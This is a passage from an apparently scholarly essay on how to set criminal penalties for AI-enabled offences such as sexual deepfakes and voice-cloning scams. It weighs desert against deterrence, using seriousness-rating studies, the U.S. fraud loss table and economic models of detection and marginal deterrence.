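Norval Morris, a law professor at the University of Chicago, drew a more modest conclusion from the same vagueness. In his view, now known as limiting retributivism, desert rules out only punishments that are clearly too harsh or too lenient. Between those limits a judge may consider deterrence, rehabilitation or the risk of reoffending, and should prefer the least severe sentence that serves those purposes.

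Von Hirsch objects that this lets equally blameworthy people receive very different amounts of blame. Suppose two men publish equally damaging deepfakes, and a court gives one of them an extra year because it expects him to do it again. The court is then treating his offence as worse than the other man's, even though it was not. Von Hirsch is willing to consider small departures from deserved punishment to serve other aims, but doubts they would achieve much, because crime rates respond little to small changes in punishment.

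Morris's limits have another weakness for a legislature setting maximum sentences, because limits that overlap cannot guarantee that a scale passes the rank test. Suppose the limits allow anything from a fine to three years for a sexual deepfake, and anything from six months to six years for a pensioner scam. A legislature could then choose three years for the deepfake and one year for the scam, which would stay within both ranges but reverse the ranking used to set them.

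Morris's caution does suit cases where the order is doubtful. Whether the pensioner scam is more serious than the deepfake, for example, depends on how long the humiliation lasts and whether the pensioner needed the savings for rent. A legislature that used deterrence to rank those two would not be treating anyone much worse than they deserve. But the pensioner scam is more serious than the same theft from a large firm on any plausible reading of the harm, and a penalty scale should reflect that whatever else the legislature wants to achieve.

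## Comparing unlike harms and fitting them on a limited scale

A legislature that knows which wrongs are worse still has to decide how much longer the sentences for them should be. The human lifespan limits those sentences, so they can't vary nearly as much as the harms people can do with AI. A voice-cloning scam may take $100 from one victim, while a catastrophe could do $1 trillion in damage, ten billion times as much. Prison terms in ordinary use run from about a month to about 40 years, a ratio of about 480. Any scale that covers both the smallest and largest harms must therefore increase penalties much more slowly than harms.

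One formula describes most kinds of compression: sentence = k × harm^b. The constant k sets the severity of the whole scale, which desert theorists largely leave to convention. The exponent b sets the spacing between sentences. To double the sentence, the harm has to double if b is 1, quadruple if b is 0.5, and grow sixteenfold if b is 0.25. Fitting a ten-billion-fold range of harm into a 480-fold range of prison terms takes an exponent of about 0.27.

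The formula only works once someone has measured the harms in the same unit. Theft can be measured in money, but humiliation and danger have no natural unit, so a legislature has to rely on people's judgement of how serious they are.

### How people rate seriousness

The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang made the best-known attempt to measure that judgement in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), in which university students, police officers and juvenile court judges rated 141 offences. They borrowed their method from S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist who studied how loud or bright things seem to people. A rater who thinks one offence is twice as serious as another gives it twice the number, so the ratings show how much offences differ in seriousness as well as how they rank. Stevens later reviewed the method's use on social questions in *A metric for the social consensus*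 (1966).

*Simultaneous Scaling of Offense Seriousness and Sentence Severity through Canonical Correlation Analysis* reports that the ratings depended on a few objective facts, such as the amount stolen and the victim's injuries, and that other researchers later replicated the result. The amount stolen has a surprisingly small effect. A thief has to steal about 60 times as much to double the seriousness of the crime, according to *How much status does money bring you?*, a blog post on the psychology of money. That implies that seriousness rises with the amount stolen raised to the power of about 0.17. Most people think stealing any amount is wrong, and a larger amount only adds to the wrong.

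Judgments of seriousness still have to be converted into sentences. In a similar experiment on 22 crimes, psychologists found that both the judged seriousness of a crime and the judged severity of its punishment grew with the square root of the prison term. Four years seems about twice as severe as one, so a crime that seems twice as serious calls for about four times the sentence. Together, the two results suggest that the sentence people find fitting for a theft grows roughly as the amount stolen to the power 0.34, so the sentence doubles when the amount is about eight times larger. This calculation is rough because it combines separate experiments, and it provides little evidence about thefts of hundreds of millions. Still, it suggests that heavily compressing the scale of sentences matches how people think about crime, and isn't only a way to fit prison terms within a human lifespan.

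People largely agree on how to rank offences but differ over how long sentences should be, as Alfred Blumstein and Jacqueline Cohen found in a 1980 study of public views on sentencing. Surveys over some 60 years have also found agreement on ranking. For *Perceptions of White-Collar Crime Seriousness* (2022), Simpson, Galvin and colleagues asked 2,050 Americans to rate ten white-collar crimes against burglary. Respondents thought crimes by organisations more serious than crimes by individuals, but their ratings varied with race and political party, and the researchers suspect that people agree less about white-collar crimes than about others. A frontier developer's false safety report would fall into the white-collar category.

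The same researchers cite a British survey from the 1980s in which people rated a £1,000 mail-order fraud on individuals as more serious than a £2,000 fraud on a large manufacturer. This matches the living-standard method's result for the pensioner and the firm. However, people who rate a crime as more serious don't necessarily want more prison for it. Respondents who rated a white-collar crime as worse than burglary were also more willing to pay for programmes to prevent it.

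### Judging a case against its own kind

People say that an eagle is large and a cabin is small, although no eagle is larger than a cabin. They compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings, usually without noticing. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) argues that moral outrage works the same way. When people consider a bad business fraud on its own, it outrages them because it is bad compared with other business frauds, and they give little weight to their own belief that bodily injury is generally worse than financial loss.

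The researchers tested this on 1,035 people eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas. Participants read about companies whose misconduct had injured or cheated someone, and chose punitive damages, the money a civil defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. Every company had annual profits of about $150 million and already owed $500,000 in compensation. In one pair of cases, a child needed hospital treatment after a childproof cap failed, and a dealer sold a leasing agency repainted cars as new. Each participant judged one case alone, then read the other, said which deserved more punishment, and judged the second. Some answered in dollars and others on a scale from 0 to 8.

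Across three such pairs, the median award for physical injury was $1 million when participants judged the case alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly. The 0-to-8 ratings shifted in the same direction, so difficulty thinking in dollars can't fully explain the effect. The researchers also asked what people would contribute to public causes, and people offered more to health programmes when they compared them with environmental ones.

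The evidence is limited to three pairs of invented cases, and the comparison always came second. The researchers also note that the direction of a comparison can exaggerate a contrast. Still, participants' first answers did not fit the ranking they gave once they saw both cases, which is awkward for anyone who sets penalties one offence at a time.

A second difficulty is turning outrage into a number. Sunstein and colleagues describe a punitive award as the product of how outrageous the conduct was, how severe the harm was, and a translation factor that converts the result into dollars. Within a single kind of case, people mostly agree on outrageousness and severity, but their moral views don't determine the translation factor. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) gives the example of groups that all rate a defendant's misconduct at 4 out of 6 but might award $500,000, $2 million or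 $10 million.

Discussion makes this worse. In a study of about 3,000 people, mock juries awarded at least as much as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand in 27 percent of cases. One jury whose members started between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $50 million. The size of the effect may differ for legislators choosing prison terms, but they too have to agree on a number without a natural starting point.

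In psychologists' experiments on loudness and brightness, people's ratings agree much better when the experimenter first assigns a number to one reference sound or light. Fixing one penalty first, as an anchor, can likewise make judgments about other penalties agree better, provided the legislature uses the same anchor across different kinds of offence.

Together, the two difficulties could plausibly explain the gap between the American penalties for sexual deepfakes and AI fraud, although the experiment included neither offence. Taking $150,000 from a pensioner looks fairly minor compared with other frauds, while a forged sex video looks very bad compared with other harassing messages. Congress chose the overall severity of the two categories separately, so the deepfake can be at the top of a short scale of penalties and the scam near the bottom of a long one. Both penalties will then look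 reasonable to anyone who compares them only with penalties for similar offences.

### Is coherence worth pursuing?

Theodore Eisenberg, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Martin Wells tested the theory on real punitive awards. They reasoned that judges should be better than juries at recognising bodily injury as the graver kind of harm, because judges see many kinds of case and a jury sees only one. Their findings, recounted in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2002), fit the theory. Juries' punitive awards were about the same multiple of compensation whether or not anyone was physically hurt, while judges' awards were a much higher multiple in cases of bodily injury.

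Eisenberg and his co-authors nonetheless called the support modest and doubted that the problem was serious. The compensatory award explained 46 to 47 percent of the variation in punitive awards, which suggested a fairly orderly system. They argued that if legal judgements were as incoherent as the experiment implied, the system should be close to collapse.

Sunstein and colleagues replied that a system can be both predictable and incoherent. Compensation is typically larger in commercial fraud than in personal injury, so punitive awards that follow compensation will be predictably larger in fraud, however outrageous the injury cases are. They added that the 46 percent refers to the logarithm of awards, while defendants pay in dollars. They also didn't expect a public outcry. People readily notice when two similar cases get different penalties, they argued, but a presidential candidate who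 campaigned on differences in penalties between unlike cases would attract little attention. The reply about predictability seems right, and it applies to prison too. A defendant can calculate the guideline range for a voice-cloning fraud quite precisely and still not know whether it makes sense relative to the penalty for a deepfake.

Mark Kelman cautioned that coherence is only one value among several, and that people sometimes judge better when they keep to one kind of case. Sunstein and colleagues largely agreed, and said they would tolerate some incoherence rather than accept penalties that were coherent but biased. In the case of deepfakes, raising the maximum to 20 years would close the gap with fraud but make the law worse.

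### Wild birds and workplaces

Statutory penalties probably show the translation problem more clearly than jury awards do, since a legislature sets penalties for a whole category at once. Sunstein and colleagues found that the maximum American civil penalty was $7,000 for a serious violation of workplace safety rules and $25,000 for illegally importing a wild bird. Within each statute, penalties generally rose with the severity of the violation. They found similar oddities in criminal law. In Illinois, they report, an assault could bring 30 days in jail, while destroying a wild bird's nest was a felony with a possible sentence of several years.

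*Bounded Evaluation* (Coglianese, 2002) showed that the birds, the best-known example, were a poor one. The $25,000 maximum applied only to people who knowingly broke the rules or were in the import business, and anyone else faced at most $500. Employers who wilfully broke safety rules faced $70,000, and the $7,000 figure was for unintentional violations. When violators with roughly the same state of mind are compared, the workplace penalty is higher in both cases.

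| State of mind | Workplace safety | Wild bird imports |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful or knowing | $70,000 | $25,000 |
| Unintentional | $7,000 | $500 |

Coglianese listed other good reasons for penalties to differ. An unsafe employer may also face workers' compensation claims, lawsuits and demands for higher wages, and the safety regulator can seek an order closing the workplace. The bird importer faces nothing comparable. Offenders also differ in wealth and in how easily regulators catch them. More broadly, Coglianese argued that people who call two penalties incoherent are often judging on one dimension and forgetting the rest, which is what Sunstein and colleagues complained of.

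Sunstein and colleagues accepted that these factors matter but doubted that Congress had weighed them. They noted that the laws protecting African elephants and bald eagles carried the same maximum fine, though nobody had shown that detection and other liability were the same for both. Their doubt is reasonable, but Coglianese's checks are still the right ones to run before calling an AI penalty anomalous. The shorter maximum for threatening to publish a forged intimate image still looks anomalous after those checks, because state of mind and available remedies can be the same whether the image is forged or real.

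Putting unlike cases in one table seems to help people notice such problems. In 1986 an official at the White House budget office listed government regulations by their cost per life saved, and the list came to dominate debate about regulation. A later study of 500 life-saving measures found that the median cost of saving a year of life was $23,000 for the aviation regulator and several million dollars for the Environmental Protection Agency. Critics replied that a single figure left out differences between the risks, such as whether people had chosen to take them.

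Texas went further and used a formula to price harm to wildlife. Officials scored each species from 0 to 3 on eight criteria, including scarcity and ecological role, then added the scores and adjusted for public demand. The formula valued a whooping crane at $7,100.50, a loggerhead turtle at $1,050.50 and an elk at $1. The elk's value looks wrong, but an objector can at least check which of the eight scores produced it.

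Sunstein and colleagues wanted a permanent commission to make such comparisons for civil penalties, but the experience with criminal penalties is discouraging. Stephen Breyer, who helped write the federal sentencing guidelines and later joined the Supreme Court, said the Sentencing Commission could not put its ranking of crimes on a rational basis because people rank crimes differently. The Commission relied mostly on past practice instead.

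### Compression in the fraud guideline

Within fraud, though, the federal guidelines have an explicit rule for spacing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026) gives the old loss table and the one in force since 1 November 2026. The table below shows six of the fifteen steps, with the resulting sentencing range for a first offender convicted of an offence such as wire fraud, before other adjustments.

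| Levels added | Loss above (old table) | Loss above (new table) | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6,500 | $9,000 | 4–10 |
| 8 | $95,000 | $150,000 | 18–24 |
| 14 | $550,000 | $750,000 | 37–46 |
| 20 | $9.5 million | $15 million | 70–87 |
| 26 | $150 million | $200 million | 135–168 |
| 30 | $550 million | $750 million | 210–262 |

Each two levels lengthen the recommended sentence by about 25 percent. Between the first and last steps of the old table there are 14 such increases, which multiply the sentence by 1.25^14, or about 23. Over the same distance the loss grows about 84,600-fold. The exponent is the logarithm of the first number divided by the logarithm of the second:

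b = ln(1.25^14) / ln(550,000,000 / 6,500) = 3.12 / 11.35 ≈ 0.28

In the new table, the loss grows about 83,300-fold over the same 14 increases, and the exponent is again 0.28. A fraudster has to take about 12 times as much to double the recommended sentence. The psychological experiments gave a figure of roughly eight times, so the guideline compresses somewhat more, but the two are close enough that its overall slope doesn't look unusual.

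The inflation adjustment kept the relative spacing of the thresholds but made the whole table more lenient. The Commission multiplied each threshold by 1.36 to match the rise in prices since 2014, then rounded the results. On average, the same dollar amount now leads to a sentence about 8 percent shorter. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessment*, 1,680 people sentenced in fiscal year 2024 would have received lower sentences under the adjusted tables.

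Rounding has made the steps uneven. A loss has to grow nearly threefold, from $55,000 to $150,000, to add two levels, but the next two are added at $200,000, only a third higher. A fraud of $260,000, about what Sanchez took with the streamer's cloned voice, added 12 levels under the old table and adds 10 under the new one. For anyone concerned about spacing, the uneven steps are a bigger problem than the average slope.

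In other tables in the same guidelines, sentences rise much more slowly with the amount of money. The price-fixing table, which uses the volume of affected sales, has an exponent of about 0.21. For burglary and robbery the exponents are about 0.10, so a burglar would have to take roughly 900 times as much to double the recommended sentence. The tables are less inconsistent than they look, because robbers frighten people and may hurt them, and the guidelines include punishment for that before adding any for the money taken. The fraud guideline measures little besides money, so money has to account for most of the difference in sentences between small and large cases.

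By the same reasoning, penalties for automated scams might need to rise steeply with the number of victims, which largely determines the harm, and penalties for sexual deepfakes more gently, because the first image already does grave damage to someone. Using the fraud exponent for every offence would make the scale uniform without improving it.

### Harms beyond the last step

The loss table stops at $750 million. Frauds of $751 million and $1 trillion both add 30 levels, so the table fails the increment test for all losses above that amount. Any purely financial catastrophe, as SB 53 defines the term, would fall into the top step if a prosecutor charged it as fraud.

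Adding more steps to the loss table would not help for long. On average, the loss grows about 2.25-fold for every two levels. A first offender at the top of the table is six levels below the level at which the guidelines recommend life imprisonment, and three more steps would reach it at a loss of about $8.5 billion. Continuing the formula to $1 trillion would give a minimum of roughly 130 years. The statutory maximum limits sentences even sooner. The range at the last step already extends past the 20-year maximum for a single count of wire fraud, though prosecutors can charge several counts.

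Deaths reach the top of the scale faster. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which works out to about $20 million a person. If a court converted one death into dollars at that rate and used the fraud table, a first offender would start at 70 to 87 months, whereas the guidelines recommend life for first-degree murder. SB 53's threshold was not designed as an exchange rate for sentencing, and it would be a bad one because it doesn't account for whether the offender meant to kill. And if one murder already brings a life sentence, a court cannot give a longer prison term to someone who deliberately kills 60,000 people than to someone who deliberately kills 60.

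A legislature can choose where on the scale to accept this loss of detail. Suppose it wants to cover losses from $10,000 to $1 trillion, with a sentence of about 30 years at the top. For every tenfold increase in loss, it could add 44 months (a logarithmic scale) or lengthen the sentence by a fixed percentage (a power law). It could also sort losses into four bands, divided, for example, at $100,000, $10 million and $1 billion. Or it could keep the fraud guideline's slope and cap the sentence where the guideline does.

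| Loss | Logarithmic | Power law | Four bands | Guideline minimum, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 6 months | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| $1 million | 94 | 17 | 48 | 37 |
| $100 million | 182 | 46 | 144 | 108 |
| $10 billion | 270 | 129 | 360 | 210 |
| $1 trillion | 358 | 360 | 360 | 210 |

The logarithmic scale is harsh on ordinary offenders, because the sentence grows nearly sixteenfold between $10,000 and $1 million but only by a third between $10 billion and $1 trillion. The power law, with an exponent of 0.22, raises the sentence by the same proportion for each tenfold increase in harm, but to fit the trillion-dollar case it gives a $1 million fraud less than half the guideline sentence. Almost every real defendant's sentence would change to accommodate a case that may never reach a court.

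Bands are easy to understand, and they suit harms that people can only measure roughly, as with von Hirsch and Jareborg's four levels of living standard. But they make penalties jump at each boundary. In the example, a loss just over $10 million brings 12 years and one just under it brings four. Wide bands also hide differences that people can measure accurately, such as sums of money. In 2026 the Sentencing Commission considered but did not adopt a proposal to remove half of the loss table's 16 tiers, as Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports. Together with the inflation adjustment, the proposal would have affected 66 percent of the people sentenced under the relevant guidelines in fiscal year 2024.

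For prison terms, a capped power law seems the best of these because it keeps the spacing regular in the range where nearly all cases fall. Like any ceiling, though, the cap fails the increment test for offenders who have already reached it, so the choice of where to set it needs a justification. When the Commission adjusted the top of the loss table in 2015 and 2026, it did so only to keep up with inflation. It kept an old choice about fraud without considering how much damage one person could now do. A human lifetime limits prison terms but not fines, so a legislature could let a company's fine keep rising with the danger well after an individual's sentence has stopped. California gives up that advantage with its $1 million cap.

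## Adjusting penalties for deterrence

Penalties based only on an offense's seriousness do not account for how many offenders escape punishment. But the chance of getting caught may matter more than the sentence to someone deciding whether to run a voice-cloning scam. Deterrence theorists start from that decision. They treat punishment as a disincentive to crime and judge a penalty by what it prevents and what it costs to impose.

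### Crime as a calculation

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham set out the main rules in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, or it is wasted. It must be larger when it is less certain or comes later. When an offender could commit either of two offences, the penalty for the worse one must be high enough to make him prefer the lesser one. No punishment should go beyond what these rules require. Bentham answered the objection that people acting in passion don't calculate by arguing that everyone calculates to some degree, especially when they are after money. His answer is more convincing for fraud than for a forged image posted in a rage.

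Economists then mostly neglected the subject until Becker (1968) put it in mathematical form in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. He argued that the state should minimise the combined cost of offences, catching offenders and punishing them. It should therefore tolerate some crime, since preventing the last few offences would cost more than the offences themselves. It should also prefer fines to prison where offenders can pay, because a fine only transfers money, while prison uses up the time of offenders and guards.

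### Harm divided by the chance of getting caught

Let g be the offender's gain, h the harm, f the fine and p the chance of having to pay it. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will offend if g is greater than p × f, the expected fine. Economists usually want the law to stop offences that do more harm than they bring in gain. The expected fine does this when it equals the harm:

p × f = h, so f = h / p

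Suppose a scammer clones a grandson's voice and takes $20,000 from a pensioner, and police catch one in 20 such scammers. If the fine equals the harm, it costs him $1,000 on average and leaves him $19,000 ahead. Dividing the harm by the 0.05 chance of being caught gives a fine of $400,000, at which he only breaks even on average. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, add the state's cost of imposing the fine. If that is $15,000, the fine rises to $415,000. The $15,000 isn't divided by 0.05 because the state spends it only on offenders it catches.

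Few scammers have $400,000. When the fine exceeds what the offender owns, the state has to add prison or accept too little deterrence. The table below leaves out the cost of imposing the fine. It assumes the scammer has $50,000, which the court takes in full if necessary, and that each month in prison is as bad for him as losing $10,000.

| Chance of getting caught | Fine the formula gives | Prison needed if he has $50,000 |
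|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40,000 | None |
| 20% | $100,000 | 5 months |
| 5% | $400,000 | 35 months |
| 1% | $2 million | 195 months |
| 0.1% | $20 million | 166 years |

The crime is the same in every row. A legislature that applied the formula literally would need a good estimate of p, because mistaking 5 percent for 1 percent turns a three-year sentence into a 16-year one.

Sexual deepfakes raise a more basic problem, since the formula counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. If a vindictive man valued his former girlfriend's humiliation at more than the harm it did her, a penalty of h / p would not deter him. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay first published in 1970, doubted that society puts any positive value on what people get out of murder, rape or arson. For such offences, the expected penalty should exceed the gain, as Bentham said, whatever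 the harm. This changes little for the scam, because the scammer can't gain more than the victim loses. For the deepfake, it replaces harm, the formula's main input, with the value the offender puts on the victim's humiliation, which nobody knows.

Bentham also wanted courts to consider profits from similar offences that a habitual offender had probably committed without getting caught. His example was coin fraud, and the idea also applies to automated scams. But a scammer with a 5 percent chance of getting caught each time commits about 20 scams for each one that leads to a fine, and a fine of h / p already covers all 20. A legislature that raised the penalty because detection is unlikely, and then again because of presumed earlier offences, would count the same scams twice.

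If only p × f matters, as in Becker's model, a state can halve its spending on detection, double the fines and get the same deterrence for less money. At the extreme, it would catch very few offenders and impose ruinous fines on them. Becker recognized some problems with this approach, including that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Polinsky and Shavell add that innocent people are sometimes fined, and that most people would rather lose a small sum for certain than face a small risk of ruin with the same average cost.

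### A reason to stop at the lesser offence

Stigler objected to extreme penalties because they treat small and large crimes alike. If a thief would lose a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Stigler called the incentive to commit the lesser crime instead of the greater one marginal deterrence. Preserving that incentive is the practical reason for the increment test, under which each further step in harm should raise the penalty.

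Suppose a scammer with a cloned voice has an elderly man on the phone. He can ask for $6,000 or for $20,000, which is everything the man has. Call the gains g1 and g2, the chances of getting caught p1 and p2, and the penalties s1 and s2, all valued in dollars. The small scam is worth g1 − p1·s1 to him and the large one g2 − p2·s2. He prefers the small one if

g1 − p1·s1 > g2 − p2·s2

which rearranges to

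p2·s2 − p1·s1 > g2 − g1

The extra expected penalty has to exceed the extra gain of $14,000. If the chance of getting caught is 5 percent either way and a month in prison is again as bad as losing $10,000, each month of sentence adds $500 to the expected penalty, so the two sentences must be more than 28 months apart.

| Sentence for small scam | Sentence for large scam | Value of small scam to him | Value of large scam to him | What he does |
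|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 36 months | $3,000 | $2,000 | Takes $6,000 |
| 24 months | 36 months | −$6,000 | $2,000 | Takes $20,000 |
| 24 months | 60 months | −$6,000 | −$10,000 | Neither |

In the second row, a legislature has quadrupled the sentence for the small scam, perhaps after a scandal, and the victim loses more than three times as much. Raising both sentences avoids this, as in the third row, but only while the sentence for the worse offence can still be increased. If a minor offence already carries a near-maximum penalty, a worse one can't be punished much more severely.

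The same thing can happen with sexual deepfakes. Suppose a man has posted one forged image of a woman and is deciding whether to send it to her employer. If a court would already give him close to the two-year maximum for the post, sending the image adds little to his expected sentence unless prosecutors charge it separately. The prospect of a long sentence also gives him more reason to frighten her out of going to the police.

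Detecting more of the worse offences can provide some of the gap. Polinsky and Shavell point out that police can discourage kidnappers from killing their victims by working harder to catch those who do. In the scam example, if police caught 9 percent of the large scams instead of 5 percent, a 24-month sentence would be enough to make them unprofitable. Shavell (1989), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, found that the argument for steeper penalties requires each offence to be equally likely to be detected, and fails if police can direct their effort at each one separately. Where a single cybercrime unit handles small and large scams with the same tools, the chances of detection are probably close enough for the argument to hold.

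Marginal deterrence requires keeping the penalty for the lesser offence low, which leads more people to commit it. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, accept this and even argue that some very minor harmful acts should be legal. Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, tested the theory on the sentences of American prisoners across states and 50 years, and their results were consistent with it. But sentencing data show how states punish, and are much weaker evidence that a scammer on the phone with a victim thinks about the difference between 24 and 36 months in prison.

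### Certainty and severity

In Becker's model, doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling its size, at least for people who are indifferent to risk. Real offenders seem to respond more to the chance. Becker knew that many judges believed this, and concluded that offenders must enjoy risk. *Deterrence*, a research review by the Carnegie Mellon criminologist Daniel Nagin, offers a simpler explanation. Someone who is arrested can lose a job and the respect of friends and family, whatever the sentence. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

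He considers five studies of imprisonment convincing. The largest effect of a long sentence came from California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense. The cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the value of preventing those crimes. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on gun homicide.

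Two of the studies concern the age at which offenders move from juvenile to adult courts and penalties rise sharply. In Florida, offending barely changed when people turned 18. In a national survey, young men who reached that age estimated their chance of going to jail for stealing a car as 5.2 percentage points higher than before, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed less crime. These findings cast doubt on the idea that a longer maximum sentence would stop an 18-year-old from forging nude images of classmates.

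In the fifth study, a randomised trial of people who had not paid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail led many to pay. Nagin infers that the first months of punishment deter far more than months added to an already long sentence. If so, the prison terms that many legislatures have only just introduced for sexual deepfakes may deter more than adding the same number of months to the 20-year maximum for wire fraud.

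Other reviews mostly agree that the likelihood of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Von Hirsch, Bottoms and colleagues (1999), in *Criminal Deterrence and Sentence Severity*, found lower crime rates where punishment was more certain. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity, but warns that all three effects are often weak. In one study, people's estimates of the risk of punishment explained only about 5 percent of the variation in drug use.

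Most of this research is about street crime, and none of the five studies tested fraud or image abuse. The nearest evidence is about tax reporting. In a 2000 talk on economic crime, printed in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *What Social Science Can Contribute to Sentencing Policy for Economic Crimes*, Nagin reported that Americans declare almost all of the income that employers and banks report to the tax authority, and almost none of the income it can't see. He also doubted that a 1 percent chance of 25 years in prison would deter as well as a 10 percent chance of two and a half years, even though both average three months.

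### Longer sentences or more police

Nobody seems to know what share of voice-cloning scams or sexual deepfakes leads to an arrest, let alone to a conviction or the return of the money. Figures on losses are easier to find. Romero-Moreno's *The enforced technical mandate* describes a 2025 theft of $18.5 million in cryptocurrency in Hong Kong, carried out with a clone of a finance manager's voice, and gives an average loss from deepfake fraud of more than $500,000. That average comes from a security vendor, and loss figures don't measure p in any case.

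The timing of Strahler's conviction, apparently the first under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, gives one rough indication of the detection rate for sexual deepfakes in the United States. It came nearly 11 months after the criminal provisions took effect, which is consistent with a very low detection rate, but also with ordinary court delays or with prosecutors preferring to charge the same conduct under state law or older statutes.

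An average detection rate might not help much, because the chance of getting caught varies widely within each offence. A teenager who shares a forged image in a school group chat is easy to trace, while someone who posts one anonymously through a foreign website may not be. Police forces could publish how many reports they receive, how often they identify a suspect, how many cases end in conviction and how much money they recover. Until they do, a legislature that raises a maximum penalty because "hardly anyone gets caught" is guessing at the detection rate, which its argument depends on most.

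Policymakers can choose between severity and certainty without those figures. Suppose 1,000 people post sexual deepfakes, police catch 5 percent and courts sentence each person caught to 12 months. That makes 50 offenders and 600 months of prison. Doubling either the sentence or the detection rate raises the total to 1,200 months, so the prison bill is the same, but the evidence favours doubling detection as a deterrent. Doubling detection also identifies another 50 offenders, some of whom the police can stop before they post more.

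More detection requires money for investigators, whereas raising a maximum penalty costs nothing at first but adds costs later. According to the Niskanen Center's policy paper *Certainty as a Foundation for Justice*, every increase in the severity of punishment on a fixed budget reduces its certainty elsewhere, because prison places are scarce. Durlauf and Nagin doubt that the benefits of current American sentences justify their costs, and tentatively favour moving money from prisons to police.

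Police may be able to act without waiting for reports by using focused deterrence, in which they and community groups directly warn a small number of known offenders and usually offer them help. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a systematic review of 50 controlled evaluations, found 23 percent less crime in the treated groups than in comparison groups. A school might be able to copy this approach if everyone there knows who is sharing deepfake images, but it is hard to see how anyone could use it on anonymous scammers.

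### When desert and deterrence disagree

Desert theorists have no reason to punish an offence more because it is easy to hide. Suppose a scammer uses a cloned voice to collect a fake $500 hospital deposit from a patient's relative, and police catch one in 200 such scammers. Another man posts a sexual deepfake of a colleague from his own account, and police catch 60 percent of people who do that. Suppose also that the deepfake does $30,000 worth of harm.

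The formula gives a fine of $500 / 0.005 = $100,000 for the scam and $30,000 / 0.6 = $50,000 for the deepfake. If neither man has any money and a month in prison replaces $10,000 of the fine, the scammer gets ten months and the other man five, although the scam did one-sixtieth of the harm. The scammer is in effect serving time for 199 other scams, which nobody has proved and which other people may have committed.

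Bentham noticed that temptation causes a similar conflict. Someone who commits fraud for an enormous reward shows less depravity than someone who does it for a small one, but deterring the first takes a heavier punishment. Bentham allowed the strength of the temptation to reduce the penalty a little, but never below the profit of the offence. He thought leniency below that level was cruel to the public and even to the offender, whose punishment would serve no purpose.

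The two approaches can be combined in several ways. Polinsky and Shavell suggest a compromise between the sentence people think fair and the one that deters best. Norval Morris's limiting retributivism would use deterrence to choose a sentence within the range the offender deserves. A stricter version allows deterrence to lower a sentence but never to raise it above what the offender deserves. The table below applies each method to the two men. It assumes that the scam deserves one month and the deepfake 12 months. For Morris's method, it assumes a range of zero to three months for the scam and six to 18 months for the deepfake.

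| Rule | Scam | Deepfake | Scam, if police catch only 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert alone | 1 month | 12 months | 1 month |
| Deterrence alone | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Average of the two | 5.5 | 8.5 | 50.5 |
| Deterrence within a deserved range | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Desert as a ceiling | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Averaging puts the two offences in the right order at first, but only by luck. When detection becomes rarer, averaging gives the small scam six times the sentence for the deepfake. The range and the ceiling both keep the offences in the right order, though the range does so here only because the two ranges don't overlap.

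The ceiling has a similar weakness. If another well-hidden scam deserves ten months, slightly less than the deepfake, the scammer would get the full ten months while the man who posted the deepfake would still get only five. A legislature can prevent this by requiring that a worse offence never get a lighter sentence than a lesser one. The deepfake would then get at least ten months, which is still within its ceiling. With that addition, desert as a ceiling seems the best of these rules, because it keeps sentences in order of seriousness and nobody serves more time than they deserve in order to deter others.

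Bentham would object that limiting the sentence to one month makes the small scam profitable. If a month in prison is equivalent to losing $10,000, a 1 in 200 chance of being caught makes the expected penalty $50, against a gain of $500. Part of the answer is to prosecute every theft the evidence supports. A scammer convicted of 400 such thefts has taken $200,000 and deserves much more than a month. Police also have to catch more scammers. With a one-month sentence, they would have to catch 5 percent, ten times as many as they do now, for the expected penalty to equal the harm.

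Polinsky and Shavell reach the same result with double parking. If people consider $100 the highest fair fine and an expected fine of $10 is needed, wardens must catch one driver in ten. With a $10,000 fine, they would need to catch only one in a thousand. But when the fair penalty is low, Polinsky and Shavell caution, each extra arrest deters less, so it may be sensible to spend less on enforcement and tolerate more offences. That could be right for double parking, but it is less attractive for scams that software can repeat a million times.

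### Offenders whom penalties don't reach

Some people will offend whatever penalty a legislature sets. For a scammer in a country that won't extradite him, p is close to zero, and dividing by it gives a sentence longer than a lifetime, which he will never serve. For such cases, Romero-Moreno proposes controls on the crime itself, including stronger identity checks, labels that record where a piece of media came from, and payment systems that cut off jurisdictions that don't comply. A state can also go after accomplices within its borders who receive or move the money.

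Becker accepted that the young, the insane and people who act on impulse probably respond less to punishment. In his model, that is usually a reason to punish them less, because a long sentence costs just as much but prevents fewer offences. Desert theorists would often agree that the young should be punished less, but because they are less to blame.

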